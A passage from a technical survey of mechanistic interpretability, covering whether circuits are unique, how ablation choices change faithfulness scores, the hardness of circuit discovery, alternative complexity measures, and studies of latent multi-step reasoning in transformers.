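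Transcoders may also do worse on the prompts that models get wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. So unfamiliar text could cause both a wrong answer and a shallow graph, even if the model reasons in as many steps as usual.

Zhao and colleagues include the influence of error nodes among their classifier's inputs, so it can use the transcoder's failures directly. When they trained the transcoders further on chat conversations, which are closer to the text an instruction-tuned model produces, the arithmetic score fell slightly, from 92.5 to 91.4, and the GSM8K score rose from 70.2 to 72.0. The results therefore don't seem very sensitive to the transcoder's training data, but incorrect steps could still have larger errors than correct ones. Comparing correct and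 incorrect steps with similar replacement scores would help separate the two explanations.

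## Checking whether the result depends on the method

A transcoder's gaps are only one way a method can affect the result. A new way of scoring edges made language models look sparse instead of dense, duplicated features lengthened paths in attribution graphs, and a different choice of gates lowered the bound on opaque serial depth. Researchers have developed several checks for such effects, mostly for extracted circuits.

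### Whether there is only one circuit

If two different circuits explain a behaviour equally well, "the size of the circuit" has no single value. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested whether this happens, using networks small enough that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on toy tasks and searched in two ways. In one search, they looked for subgraphs that reproduce the network's behaviour, and then for ways to read each subgraph as an algorithm. In the other, they started with candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that could hold their variables. An algorithm counted as a match if changing one of its variables had the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

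Both searches led to more than one answer. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Méloux and colleagues found several circuits with no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extends the finding to Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers changed the statistics of the inputs but kept the task the same, their search returned circuits with different edges that did the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The two results are compatible because changing the inputs can affect a search differently from changing the analysis. Reporting the smallest circuit is reasonable if the circuits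 are interchangeable, but otherwise their sizes may describe different computations.

Some of the variation is noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits found in the same model on resampled data can have little overlap. An edge's effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt, and gradient-based estimates add further error, so the noise is often larger than the signal. More data or better estimates could reduce this instability, but they can't help if several circuits are equally good.

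*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) avoids the search problem by testing every subset of a small group of neurons. In three families of pre-trained models, alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Perhaps this is because many different sets of neurons can each contribute enough to decide between answers with similar scores. If so, circuit sizes are least well defined on low-confidence inputs.

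### Two duplicate heads

Redundancy is the simplest reason a circuit may not be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, which we can think of as two duplicate attention heads, A and B. The input X is 0 or 1, each head copies it, and the output is 1 if at least one head gives 1.

The table shows what happens when X is 1. Each circuit replaces the heads it leaves out with 0. In the last two columns, a researcher also sets one head to 0 in both the model and the circuit.

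| | No further change | A set to 0 | B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four circuits match the model in the first column, so faithfulness doesn't distinguish them. Requiring the circuit to be minimal leaves two candidates, A alone and B alone. Only the circuit with both heads matches the model in every column, so only that one passes Wang and colleagues' completeness test.

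The circuit's size is therefore 1 if size means the smallest number of heads that can do the task, and 2 if it means all the heads that can do it. Both measurements are legitimate. If a computation has ten steps, each with a duplicate pair of heads, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal circuits of ten heads and one complete circuit of twenty.

Depth can also have two values. The indirect-object circuit has a shorter and a longer route for the signal that a name is repeated. If either route were enough by itself, the longest path would be three heads in one minimal circuit and four in another.

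Real heads add their outputs together, so the choice of metric matters too. Suppose each of two duplicate heads raises the score for "Mary" by 2 relative to "John". Removing one head cuts the gap from 4 to 2, but "Mary" still scores higher. One head is therefore enough if the researcher measures accuracy, but both are needed to recover 90% of the gap.

### Changing the ablation

Even when the circuit stays the same, its faithfulness score depends on how one measures it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

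- how finely to divide the network (for example, into heads or neurons)
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to replace them with
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

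Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit, which had recovered 87% of the model's score in Wang and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges instead raised the score substantially. When Miller and colleagues also kept each edge only at the tokens where the circuit uses it, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit typically favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. This result worried them because this version of the test best matches the original claim.

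Ablating at every token position lowered the score, as did taking replacement values from a single prompt with different names instead of averaging over many prompts. The score also depended on the number of prompts in the average and on which of the two names came first.

The circuit's score also depended on whether the gaps were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's gap by the full model's. In an invented example, the full model's gap between the two names is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or about 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average about 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by dividing first, and they found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average while overshooting the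 full model's gap on some prompts and undershooting it on others.

These choices can also change which circuit is correct. Conmy and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that a compiler had built to compute the proportion of x's in a text so far. One of its edges carries only token positions. Replacing the edge's value with zeros destroys this information and breaks the program, so the edge counts as part of the circuit under this test. Replacing it with the value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge doesn't count under that one.

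This explains why ACDC had seemed to do poorly when it replaced activations with values from contrast prompts. Conmy and colleagues had compared its output with the circuit that is correct when activations are replaced with zeros. When Miller and colleagues compared it with the circuit that is correct for contrast values, ACDC had recovered that circuit perfectly. Two other algorithms did too, once they also worked with edges.

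Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task. In the indirect-object task, replacing activations with zeros also tests the components that decide a name should come next, while replacing them with averages over similar sentences does not. An edge count therefore needs a stated ablation method, just as a circuit depth for parity needs a list of permitted gates.

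### Formal tests of six circuits

A faithfulness score also needs a standard of comparison, since there is no obvious point at which 87% becomes good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence** tests whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. On a random prompt, the circuit should score higher than the full model about half the time, within 10 percentage points.
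- **Independence** tests whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit. Without the circuit, the rest of the network's score should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality** tests for unnecessary edges. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. Removing a real edge should matter more than removing at least 90% of these random ones.

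The tests covered the two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found by hand in trained transformers. The indirect-object and date circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the induction and docstring circuits come from smaller models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion of x's | pass | pass | pass |
| Compiled: reverse a list | pass | pass | pass |
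| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Dates | fail | fail | fail |

Failing the equivalence test is weaker evidence against a circuit than it looks, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 lower than the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scores far higher on half the prompts and far lower on the rest would pass.

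A pass is also weak evidence. A circuit passes these tests unless they detect a violation, so a small sample makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real violations. The docstring circuit passed the minimality test, yet the researchers could remove a few of its edges without affecting its faithfulness. That test compared the circuit's edges with random edges that had almost no effect, so an edge needed only a small effect to pass.

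The failures on minimality have the clearest implications for circuit size. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the dates circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Every node in the indirect-object circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test, but that test allowed other nodes to be missing, so a backup head could pass if it had an effect once the main heads were gone. Shi and colleagues removed edges from an otherwise intact circuit, where a backup head has little effect. Their test therefore tends to count redundant parts as unnecessary, even though a complete circuit has to include them.

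In more lenient tests, the indirect-object and dates circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. The hand-found circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even if their exact edge counts are unreliable.

Knocking out a circuit was a poor test by itself. Removing the indirect-object or dates circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the removed activations were replaced with values from contrast prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros.

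### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding the smallest faithful circuit is intractable in general, even for a given ablation. They studied MLPs, treating each neuron as a separate part and removing neurons by setting them to zero.

Trying every subset of neurons is infeasible, since a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A cleverer method might avoid most of that work, but deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. If P and NP differ, as most theorists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. For a circuit that must work on all possible inputs, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder still.

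Restricting the search for the smallest sufficient circuit to shallow networks or shallow circuits doesn't make it tractable. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or as close to it in percentage terms as the user likes. Counting the sufficient circuits is also hard, so one can't easily tell how many others exist besides the one found.

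Adolfi and colleagues suggest settling for a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. A simple way to find one is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most one run of the network per neuron. But the other neurons in the circuit may all be superfluous, so it can be far larger than the minimum. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which also removes parts one at a time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits and unlikely to find minimal ones.

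These are worst-case results, and training might produce networks whose circuits are easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. One hopeful result is that redundancy can feasibly be tested in a small chosen group, by checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of any subset of it. Ten heads have only 1,023 non-empty subsets, but the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million.

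*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to automate circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Finding the smallest circuit is computationally hard, so any such method must either take very long on some networks or guarantee something weaker than finding it.

### Reading an algorithm into a network

Some researchers describe a network by an algorithm instead of a subgraph, which could give a more natural count of steps. They often use causal abstraction, in which a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's activations and changing the algorithm's variables have matching effects.

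For the indirect-object task, the algorithm might have a single variable that records which of the two names is repeated. In the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, it is the second name, so the answer is "Mary". To test the algorithm:

1. Run the network on this sentence and on one in which the first name is repeated.
2. Apply an alignment map, which rewrites each hidden vector in new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable.
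3. Copy those coordinates from the other sentence into this one and convert the vector back.
4. Let the network finish. It should now answer "John".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers train the map to maximize this share and usually allow only linear maps.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction, *any* algorithm for a task fits *any* network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, and that some hidden vector produces each possible output. Roughly, the map can then identify both inputs, compute the algorithm's output and select a hidden vector that produces it. The theorem still requires the algorithm's steps to fit into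 the network's layers in order, so the map can't make a shallow network appear to run an arbitrarily long chain of steps.

The effect also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible nonlinear map to fit the algorithm to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The map reached perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a different task, nonlinear maps fitted two algorithms with different numbers of intermediate variables to a trained three-layer MLP, almost perfectly at every layer. With linear maps, the fit dropped sharply at the third layer. Researchers use such drops to work out where a step happens.

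A useful check is to test the map on names it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues did this, the map failed, as it would if it had only memorised what to do with each name. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps also followed the model's own ability during training much more closely than the accuracy of nonlinear maps did.

One reply is to keep the maps linear. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a nonlinear causal variable in a pre-trained language model, so this restriction may exclude little. But linear maps don't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can also link unrelated features into a spurious pathway, such as one in which the subject's gender appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

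*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even a perfect match under interventions doesn't reveal where in the network a variable is represented unless each variable has its own separate block. This matters for depth because ordering two steps requires knowing which parts of the network carry them out.

One can also compare networks without choosing an algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compresses each circuit into a single chain of representations and compares the chains. But the chain's length is part of the definition, so it can't be used to measure depth.

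### Ranges and fixed methods

The most direct response to these problems is to report a range of circuit sizes. Researchers can repeat the search on resampled prompts, with different ablations and faithfulness thresholds, and give the smallest and largest sizes. They can also report a minimal and a complete circuit separately, since the difference between them roughly measures redundancy. But a range covers only the methods tried, and Adolfi and colleagues' results mean that an untried search might still find a much smaller circuit.

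Alternatively, one can keep the method the same and compare inputs. An edge count of 500 may mean little by itself, but if the same procedure gives 500 for one kind of problem and 2,000 for another, the difference might be real. This works if the method's errors are about the same for both kinds, but they may not be, because noise differs between prompts and alternative circuits seem to be more common when the model is unsure. Harder problems could then produce different circuit sizes even if the model computed them in the same way.

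Other researchers avoid choosing a subgraph by measuring the complexity of the whole network, using the length of a proof, the shape of the network's loss, or the length of a description of its weights.

### The length of a compact proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses proofs that a model performs at least as well as some bound b:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[f(x, M(x))] \ge b$$

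Here M is the model, D is the distribution of inputs, and f scores an output, for example 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The length of a proof is the computation needed to check it. If a short proof gives a bound close to the true accuracy, whoever wrote it must have understood something about how the model works.

The paper tests small transformers that find the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, one could run the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. If an attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, one could instead check, for each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers, that the head attends sufficiently more to the larger one. This takes far less computation, but the proof must allow for the worst case in everything left unchecked, so b falls.

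The researcher doesn't have to choose between duplicate heads, because the proof covers the whole network and must account for both. But the result still depends on which proof the researcher finds. Nobody knows whether a shorter one exists, so a published length is an upper bound on the shortest possible length, and it can be interpreted only together with the value of b that the proof achieves.

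The method has also been applied only to toy models with one attention layer and no MLPs or normalisation. The main obstacle to using it on larger models is that trained networks contain many small errors with no apparent structure. A proof has to assume that these errors all add up in the worst possible way, which can make the bound useless when there are many components. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases, which would not strictly be proofs.

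### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set. It comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) developed a way to estimate it for neural networks. Starting from the trained weights w\*, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, for small ε

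$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where c is a constant and λ is the coefficient. A larger λ means that the volume shrinks faster as ε falls, so fewer nearby settings of the weights work almost as well.

Duplicate heads again make a good test case. Suppose a task needs a total signal of strength 1.

| Network | Loss | Weights with loss at most ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head of strength a | (a − 1)² | an interval of length 2√ε | 1/2 |
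| Two duplicate heads, a and b | (a + b − 1)² | a strip with width proportional to √ε | 1/2 |
| Two heads with separate jobs | (a − 1)² + (b − 1)² | a disc of area πε | 1 |

The duplicate head adds a weight but no complexity, because only the sum of the two heads' strengths matters, whereas a head with a separate function does add complexity. The coefficient therefore has one value in the case where circuit size had two.

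In a real network nobody can compute the volume directly. The estimate instead uses random samples of weights near w\*, with low-loss weights more likely to appear:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

L_n is the average loss on n examples, and the expectation is over the sampled weights. With a million examples, n/ln n is about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 724.

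The samples come from a noisy version of training, and the estimate depends on the step size and on how strongly the sampler pulls the weights back towards w\*. If training stopped short of a minimum, the sampler may find weights with a lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. The estimate also depends on the choice of examples, since varying weights that affect only French text doesn't change the loss on English examples.

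For questions about reasoning, the larger limitation is that λ describes the weights, averaged over many inputs. It doesn't measure the complexity of a single forward pass or show the order of the steps.

### Description length in parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights themselves. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write a network's weights W as a sum of C components:

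$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

They train the components to meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple. A simple component has low rank, so it reads from and writes to only a few directions.

The last two conditions amount to a short description of what the network does on an input x. In simplified form, its length is

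$$D(x) = \sum_{c\in A(x)} (\log_2 C + k\,r_c)$$

where A(x) is the set of components the input needs, r_c is the rank of component c, and k is the cost of one unit of rank. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and k is 100 bits. An input that needs three components with ranks 1, 1 and 2 then has a description length of 3 × 10 + 4 × 100 = 430 bits.

Unlike the local learning coefficient, this figure can differ from one input to the next. Its components also don't have to match individual heads or layers. Two duplicate heads that always work together can form one component, and a single head that does two jobs can be split between two components.

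Instead of choosing a subgraph, though, the researcher has to choose how many components to allow and how to balance having few against keeping each one simple. A higher k favours a larger number of simpler components. Different choices may give different decompositions, and training may not find the shortest description for any of them. The original method was sensitive to these settings and worked only on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) is more robust, but they demonstrated it only on slightly larger models.

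A component can also span several layers. If a network looks up a state in one layer and its capital in a later one, and always does the two together, a single component may cover both steps. The description is then shorter, but it no longer shows the order of the steps.

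## Testing whether a measure tracks reasoning

Different methods can give the same value for a measure even if the measure is unrelated to reasoning. To test for a connection, researchers need tasks where they know what the model has to work out, and a clear idea of what values the measure should take on those tasks.

### Three things a measure could track

The claim that a measure tracks reasoning might mean that the measure rises with the number of required serial steps, which is the smallest number of steps a task needs when each must wait for the one before it. It might instead mean that the measure predicts which answers are correct, or that it separates answers the model computes from answers it recalls.

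A measure can do one of these and fail at the others. For example, working out the 1,000th prime number takes a long calculation, but a model that has often seen the answer, 7,919, in its training text can recall it.

| What the model does | Serial steps | Answer | Computed or recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines ten permutations one by one | many | right | computed |
| Recalls the 1,000th prime | few | right | recalled |
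| Applies five rules in order and slips on the last | several | wrong | computed |
| Completes a familiar quotation with a rare word | few | right | recalled |

Computation density tends to be higher for rare words, and selecting a rare word may use a large part of the network without any inference. High density therefore may not indicate reasoning. The deep-thinking ratio is also an uncertain measure of reasoning, because it predicts accuracy in some tests but doesn't rise with difficulty.

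The number of steps required is also a property of the task, while most of these measures describe what one model did. A transformer can track 500 moves along a corridor in two layers, so a measure that stays low on that task may be accurate. Testing a measure against the number of steps therefore requires knowing which method the model used.

Studies of a single task can't establish whether a measure tracks reasoning. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (Zhang, Hu and Wang, 2025) infers a "thought process" for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task from how much each token matters at each layer. Every prompt in that task needs the same steps, so the result can't show whether that process changes when a problem needs more steps.

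### A model that climbs trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, varied the number of steps in a task and worked out how the model carried them out. They trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's 15 edges, then names the goal (a node at the end of a branch) and the root. The model must write the path from the root to the goal without any intermediate notes. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 trees outside its training data.

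The first move is the hardest. A node can have two children but only one parent, so the natural way to find the path is to start at the goal and work upwards. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the same point about models that write the path out in both directions. Brinkmann and colleagues' model does the upward search inside a single pass:

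1. The head in layer 1 copies the upper node of each edge to the position of the lower one. The model also copies the goal to the final position.
2. The head in layer 2 finds the edge that leads to the goal and copies the goal's parent to the final position.
3. The head in each later layer climbs one more edge.

Six layers can therefore climb five edges. If the root is only four edges above the goal, the head in layer 6 doesn't climb. In this model, then, the number of layers that climb depends on the input and matches the number of steps.

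To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the outputs of heads between trees. According to the account, the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable between trees with the same node in that position. Such swaps preserved close to 100% of the model's performance on paths of up to five edges.

For longer paths, the model climbs from several nodes at once, using the positions of tokens it no longer needs as working memory. If the final position holds the stretch from the goal up to node B, and another position holds the stretch from B up to node A, the final position can copy the second stretch and extend its path by several edges in one layer. When the researchers replaced the contents of these extra positions after layer 4 with contents from another tree, performance was unaffected on paths of up to four edges, hardly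 changed on paths of five edges, and dropped sharply on longer paths. As a fallback on long paths, the model also favours children of the current node that are not dead ends.

A path of ten edges thus doesn't take ten sequential steps, and six attention heads couldn't perform that many in sequence anyway. A good measure of depth should rise until the path has five edges and then level off, though a measure of size might keep rising because more positions take part. A researcher who expected depth to keep rising with path length would reject a measure that was working properly.

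Brinkmann and colleagues didn't calculate any general measure of depth or size, so we can't tell from their results whether such a measure tracks reasoning. They also analysed only prompts that list the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards, although they trained the model on shuffled lists.

### Layers and reasoning length in synthetic maths

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used problems that look more like ordinary school maths. A program generated each problem. The sentences, in shuffled order, define quantities in terms of one another, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio, and the problem ends with a question about one of these quantities. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small.

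The models write out their solutions, so no single pass has to do all the arithmetic. But the solutions in the training data include only the quantities that the answer depends on, so a model has to work out which quantities those are before it writes the first line.

Ye and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to tell whether a given quantity was needed to answer the question. In a 20-layer model, probes on early layers did well for quantities close to the one in the question, but only probes on later layers did well for those up to eight links away. The model seems to trace the dependencies backwards from layer to layer.

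A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, but these probes often made the same mistakes as the model. On one of the hardest test sets, a probe correctly classified 92% of all quantities, but among the unnecessary quantities that the model later calculated, it had classified 76% as necessary. This evidence is correlational, not interventional, though the overlap would be an odd coincidence if the model didn't use the information the probe was reading.

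They also compared models with different numbers of layers but about the same number of parameters. The table shows accuracy averaged over all their test sets. The larger models have about twice as many parameters as the smaller ones. The last column gives the approximate NLS depth of the smaller models, calculated with Sheffield and colleagues' approximation for a context of 2,048 tokens.

| Layers | Smaller models | Larger models | Approximate NLS depth |
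|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.2% | 68.6% | 288 |
| 8 | 90.3% | 91.3% | 544 |
| 12 | 91.9% | 92.1% | 816 |
| 16 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 1,088 |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.7% | 1,360 |

Going from 4 to 8 layers adds about 20 percentage points to accuracy, while doubling the number of parameters never adds more than 2.5. The gap is widest on long problems. The training problems had at most 21 operations. On problems with 32, the smaller 20-layer model solved 87.4%, compared with 27.3% for the larger 4-layer model.

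Beyond 8 layers, though, another 12 layers add less than 4 points, so depth matters here mainly in models with fewer than 8 layers.

The results can't show whether NLS depth predicts ability better than the number of layers does. For these models the approximation gives 68 or 72 steps per layer, so the two measures are nearly proportional. Separating them would require models with the same number of layers but different NLS depths, such as looped and ordinary transformers.

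Ye and colleagues do not conclude that t steps of reasoning need t layers, because a single layer might carry out more than one step, perhaps less accurately. If the training solutions spelled out the backward search, the models could also do that search in text and would need less depth.

### Questions with two or more hops

In the tree and maths problems, the prompt contains everything the model needs. Questions about learned facts are harder to control. The question about Dallas takes two hops, to Texas and then to Austin, unless the model has learned to associate "Dallas" directly with "Austin".

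*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, addresses this by excluding questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. One of its examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" because that country often appears near her name or is a common answer to such questions.

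A stricter approach uses invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on made-up facts, then asking them questions that combined two facts. Without a chain of thought, the models failed when both facts were made up but could succeed when one was a real fact from their original training.

Both kinds of question take two hops, and the network has the same number of layers for each, so the number of layers can't explain why the model fails on one kind. The cause may be how a model stores facts it learns in fine-tuning. If so, a failure on two-hop questions isn't good evidence of a limit on depth.

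Training models from scratch lets researchers control how a model learns each fact. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three or four hops. The models learned to answer without a chain of thought, but the number of layers they needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the training data they needed grew exponentially. A model that can answer three-hop questions but not four-hop ones may therefore have enough layers but too little training data. Teaching easier questions first reduced the data needed but didn't remove the problem.

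*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) describes a useful way to test whether a model composes facts or has memorised particular combinations of them. The researchers split 10,000 simple facts into 8,000 that could appear in three-hop training questions and 2,000 that could not. Each hop in a test question can use either type of fact, which gives eight test sets of 1,000 questions each. A model that has learned a general procedure should do well on all eight, while one that has memorised combinations should fail when a hop uses a fact it has never had to combine.

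*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the intermediate answers appear in successive layers when a model takes several hops. It decodes the entities in two-, three- and four-hop questions from the internal vectors of GPT-J and Llama 3, and records the earliest layer at which each entity appears. Even a clear order would need careful interpretation, because an answer might become decodable early when the model has a good guess, even if a later layer still has to work it out. Measures that rely on the logit lens have the same weakness.

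### Path-finding in stronger models

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) also used path-finding, but tested much larger models. Their graphs have several branches of equal length that start at a central node. The prompt gives the graph's edges and the end node of one branch, and the model has to name the first node on that branch. The branches look alike, so a model can do better than guessing only by connecting the end node to the first.

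The researchers trained or fine-tuned each model on a single path length and gave it feedback only on the final answer. A model counts as reaching a length if it does detectably better than guessing, which is a lenient criterion.

| Model | Longest path it learned |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters | 3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with examples in the prompt and reasoning turned off | 7 |

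Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so its true limit may be higher than they measured. OpenAI has since released stronger models. When Xu and colleagues let models write out the search, the models handled paths of 20 edges easily after only 20 training updates.

The number of layers explains very little of this. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help it get past three. Qwen-2.5 32B has 64 layers, eight times as many, and still reached at most five. The larger models handled many more branches, so scale mostly improved the breadth of the search.

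Language models trained only on paths of six, seven or eight edges never did better than guessing, but models trained on paths of five edges could solve paths of up to eight. The network can evidently carry out the longer search, but it doesn't learn the procedure from training on the longer paths alone. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long problems.

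"Five steps" is a loose description of what these models do. On a path of five edges, a model working back from the end needs four lookups to reach the first node after the start. It could also use fewer rounds by doubling the total distance covered, as in the method for graph connectivity. On a path of eight edges, going back seven edges takes seven lookups one at a time, but only four rounds if the totals after each round are 1, 2, 4 and 7 edges. Xu and colleagues' attention maps suggest that the small model follows the path backwards. The evidence for the large models is only indirect. When they erred on paths longer than those in training, they usually named a node further along the correct branch, as if they had run out of steps on the way back.

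### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

A model may also have to work something out before writing it. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences like this.

Under one definition, a model is doing latent planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word, and also causes it to write a suitable context first. Decoding a future word from the model's vectors isn't enough to show this, because when a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, the next numbers are very predictable without a plan. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) gives a similar warning about probes, which can sometimes predict how long a chain of thought will be. In the parity task, that length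 is roughly proportional to the length of the input, which the model can see.

The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and accuracy rose steadily with size among the models in between. Hanna and Ameisen traced the choice with attribution graphs and found features for the planned word, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five corrected many of the models' errors, but multiplying random features didn't help.

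A follow-up experiment amplified the planning features while freezing all the others, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Their effect was much weaker than without the freezing. The planned word must therefore act partly through intermediate features, such as ones that promote "an". Interventions have rarely confirmed a link in the middle of a path, and a measure of depth has to count such links correctly.

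The results for "a" and "an" also show how answer frequency can distort a measure. When the right word was "an", a larger share of the influence in the graph passed through planning features in correct predictions than in incorrect ones. When it was "a", the difference was smaller and reversed. "A" is much more common, so a model can often get it right without planning. A study that pooled the two cases might find no relation between planning and correctness, or one that depended on how many sentences of each kind it included.

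The models showed little planning when writing rhyming couplets. Changing the rhyme-sound features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme at the end of the second, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The largest model sometimes seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning improves with scale is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that scale barely extends the search, because the tasks require different skills. Choosing "an" requires looking ahead by one word, and ordinary text contains many more examples of this than of long searches through unfamiliar graphs.

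### Layer count and NLS depth across models

These results are fairly consistent. Among models with the same training and about the same size, the number of layers limits how much a model can work out in one pass, as the maths problems and Yao and colleagues' results show. The number of layers is a poor guide to this limit when comparing models with different training.

A model with more layers doesn't necessarily use a deeper mechanism. *A Implies B* found the same four groups of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, but the larger model's circuit was slightly more parallel and had extra heads for the words "and" and "or". A capable model may solve a problem in fewer sequential steps because it has more capacity to work on several parts at once.

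None of these studies calculates NLS depth. Calculating it for ordinary transformers would add little, since it follows the number of layers so closely. It would be more useful to compare a looped model with an ordinary one that has the same parameters and training data. If NLS depth matters, the looped model should learn longer paths. Otherwise, the loops may be refining the same result, as late layers often do.

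### A test that could fail

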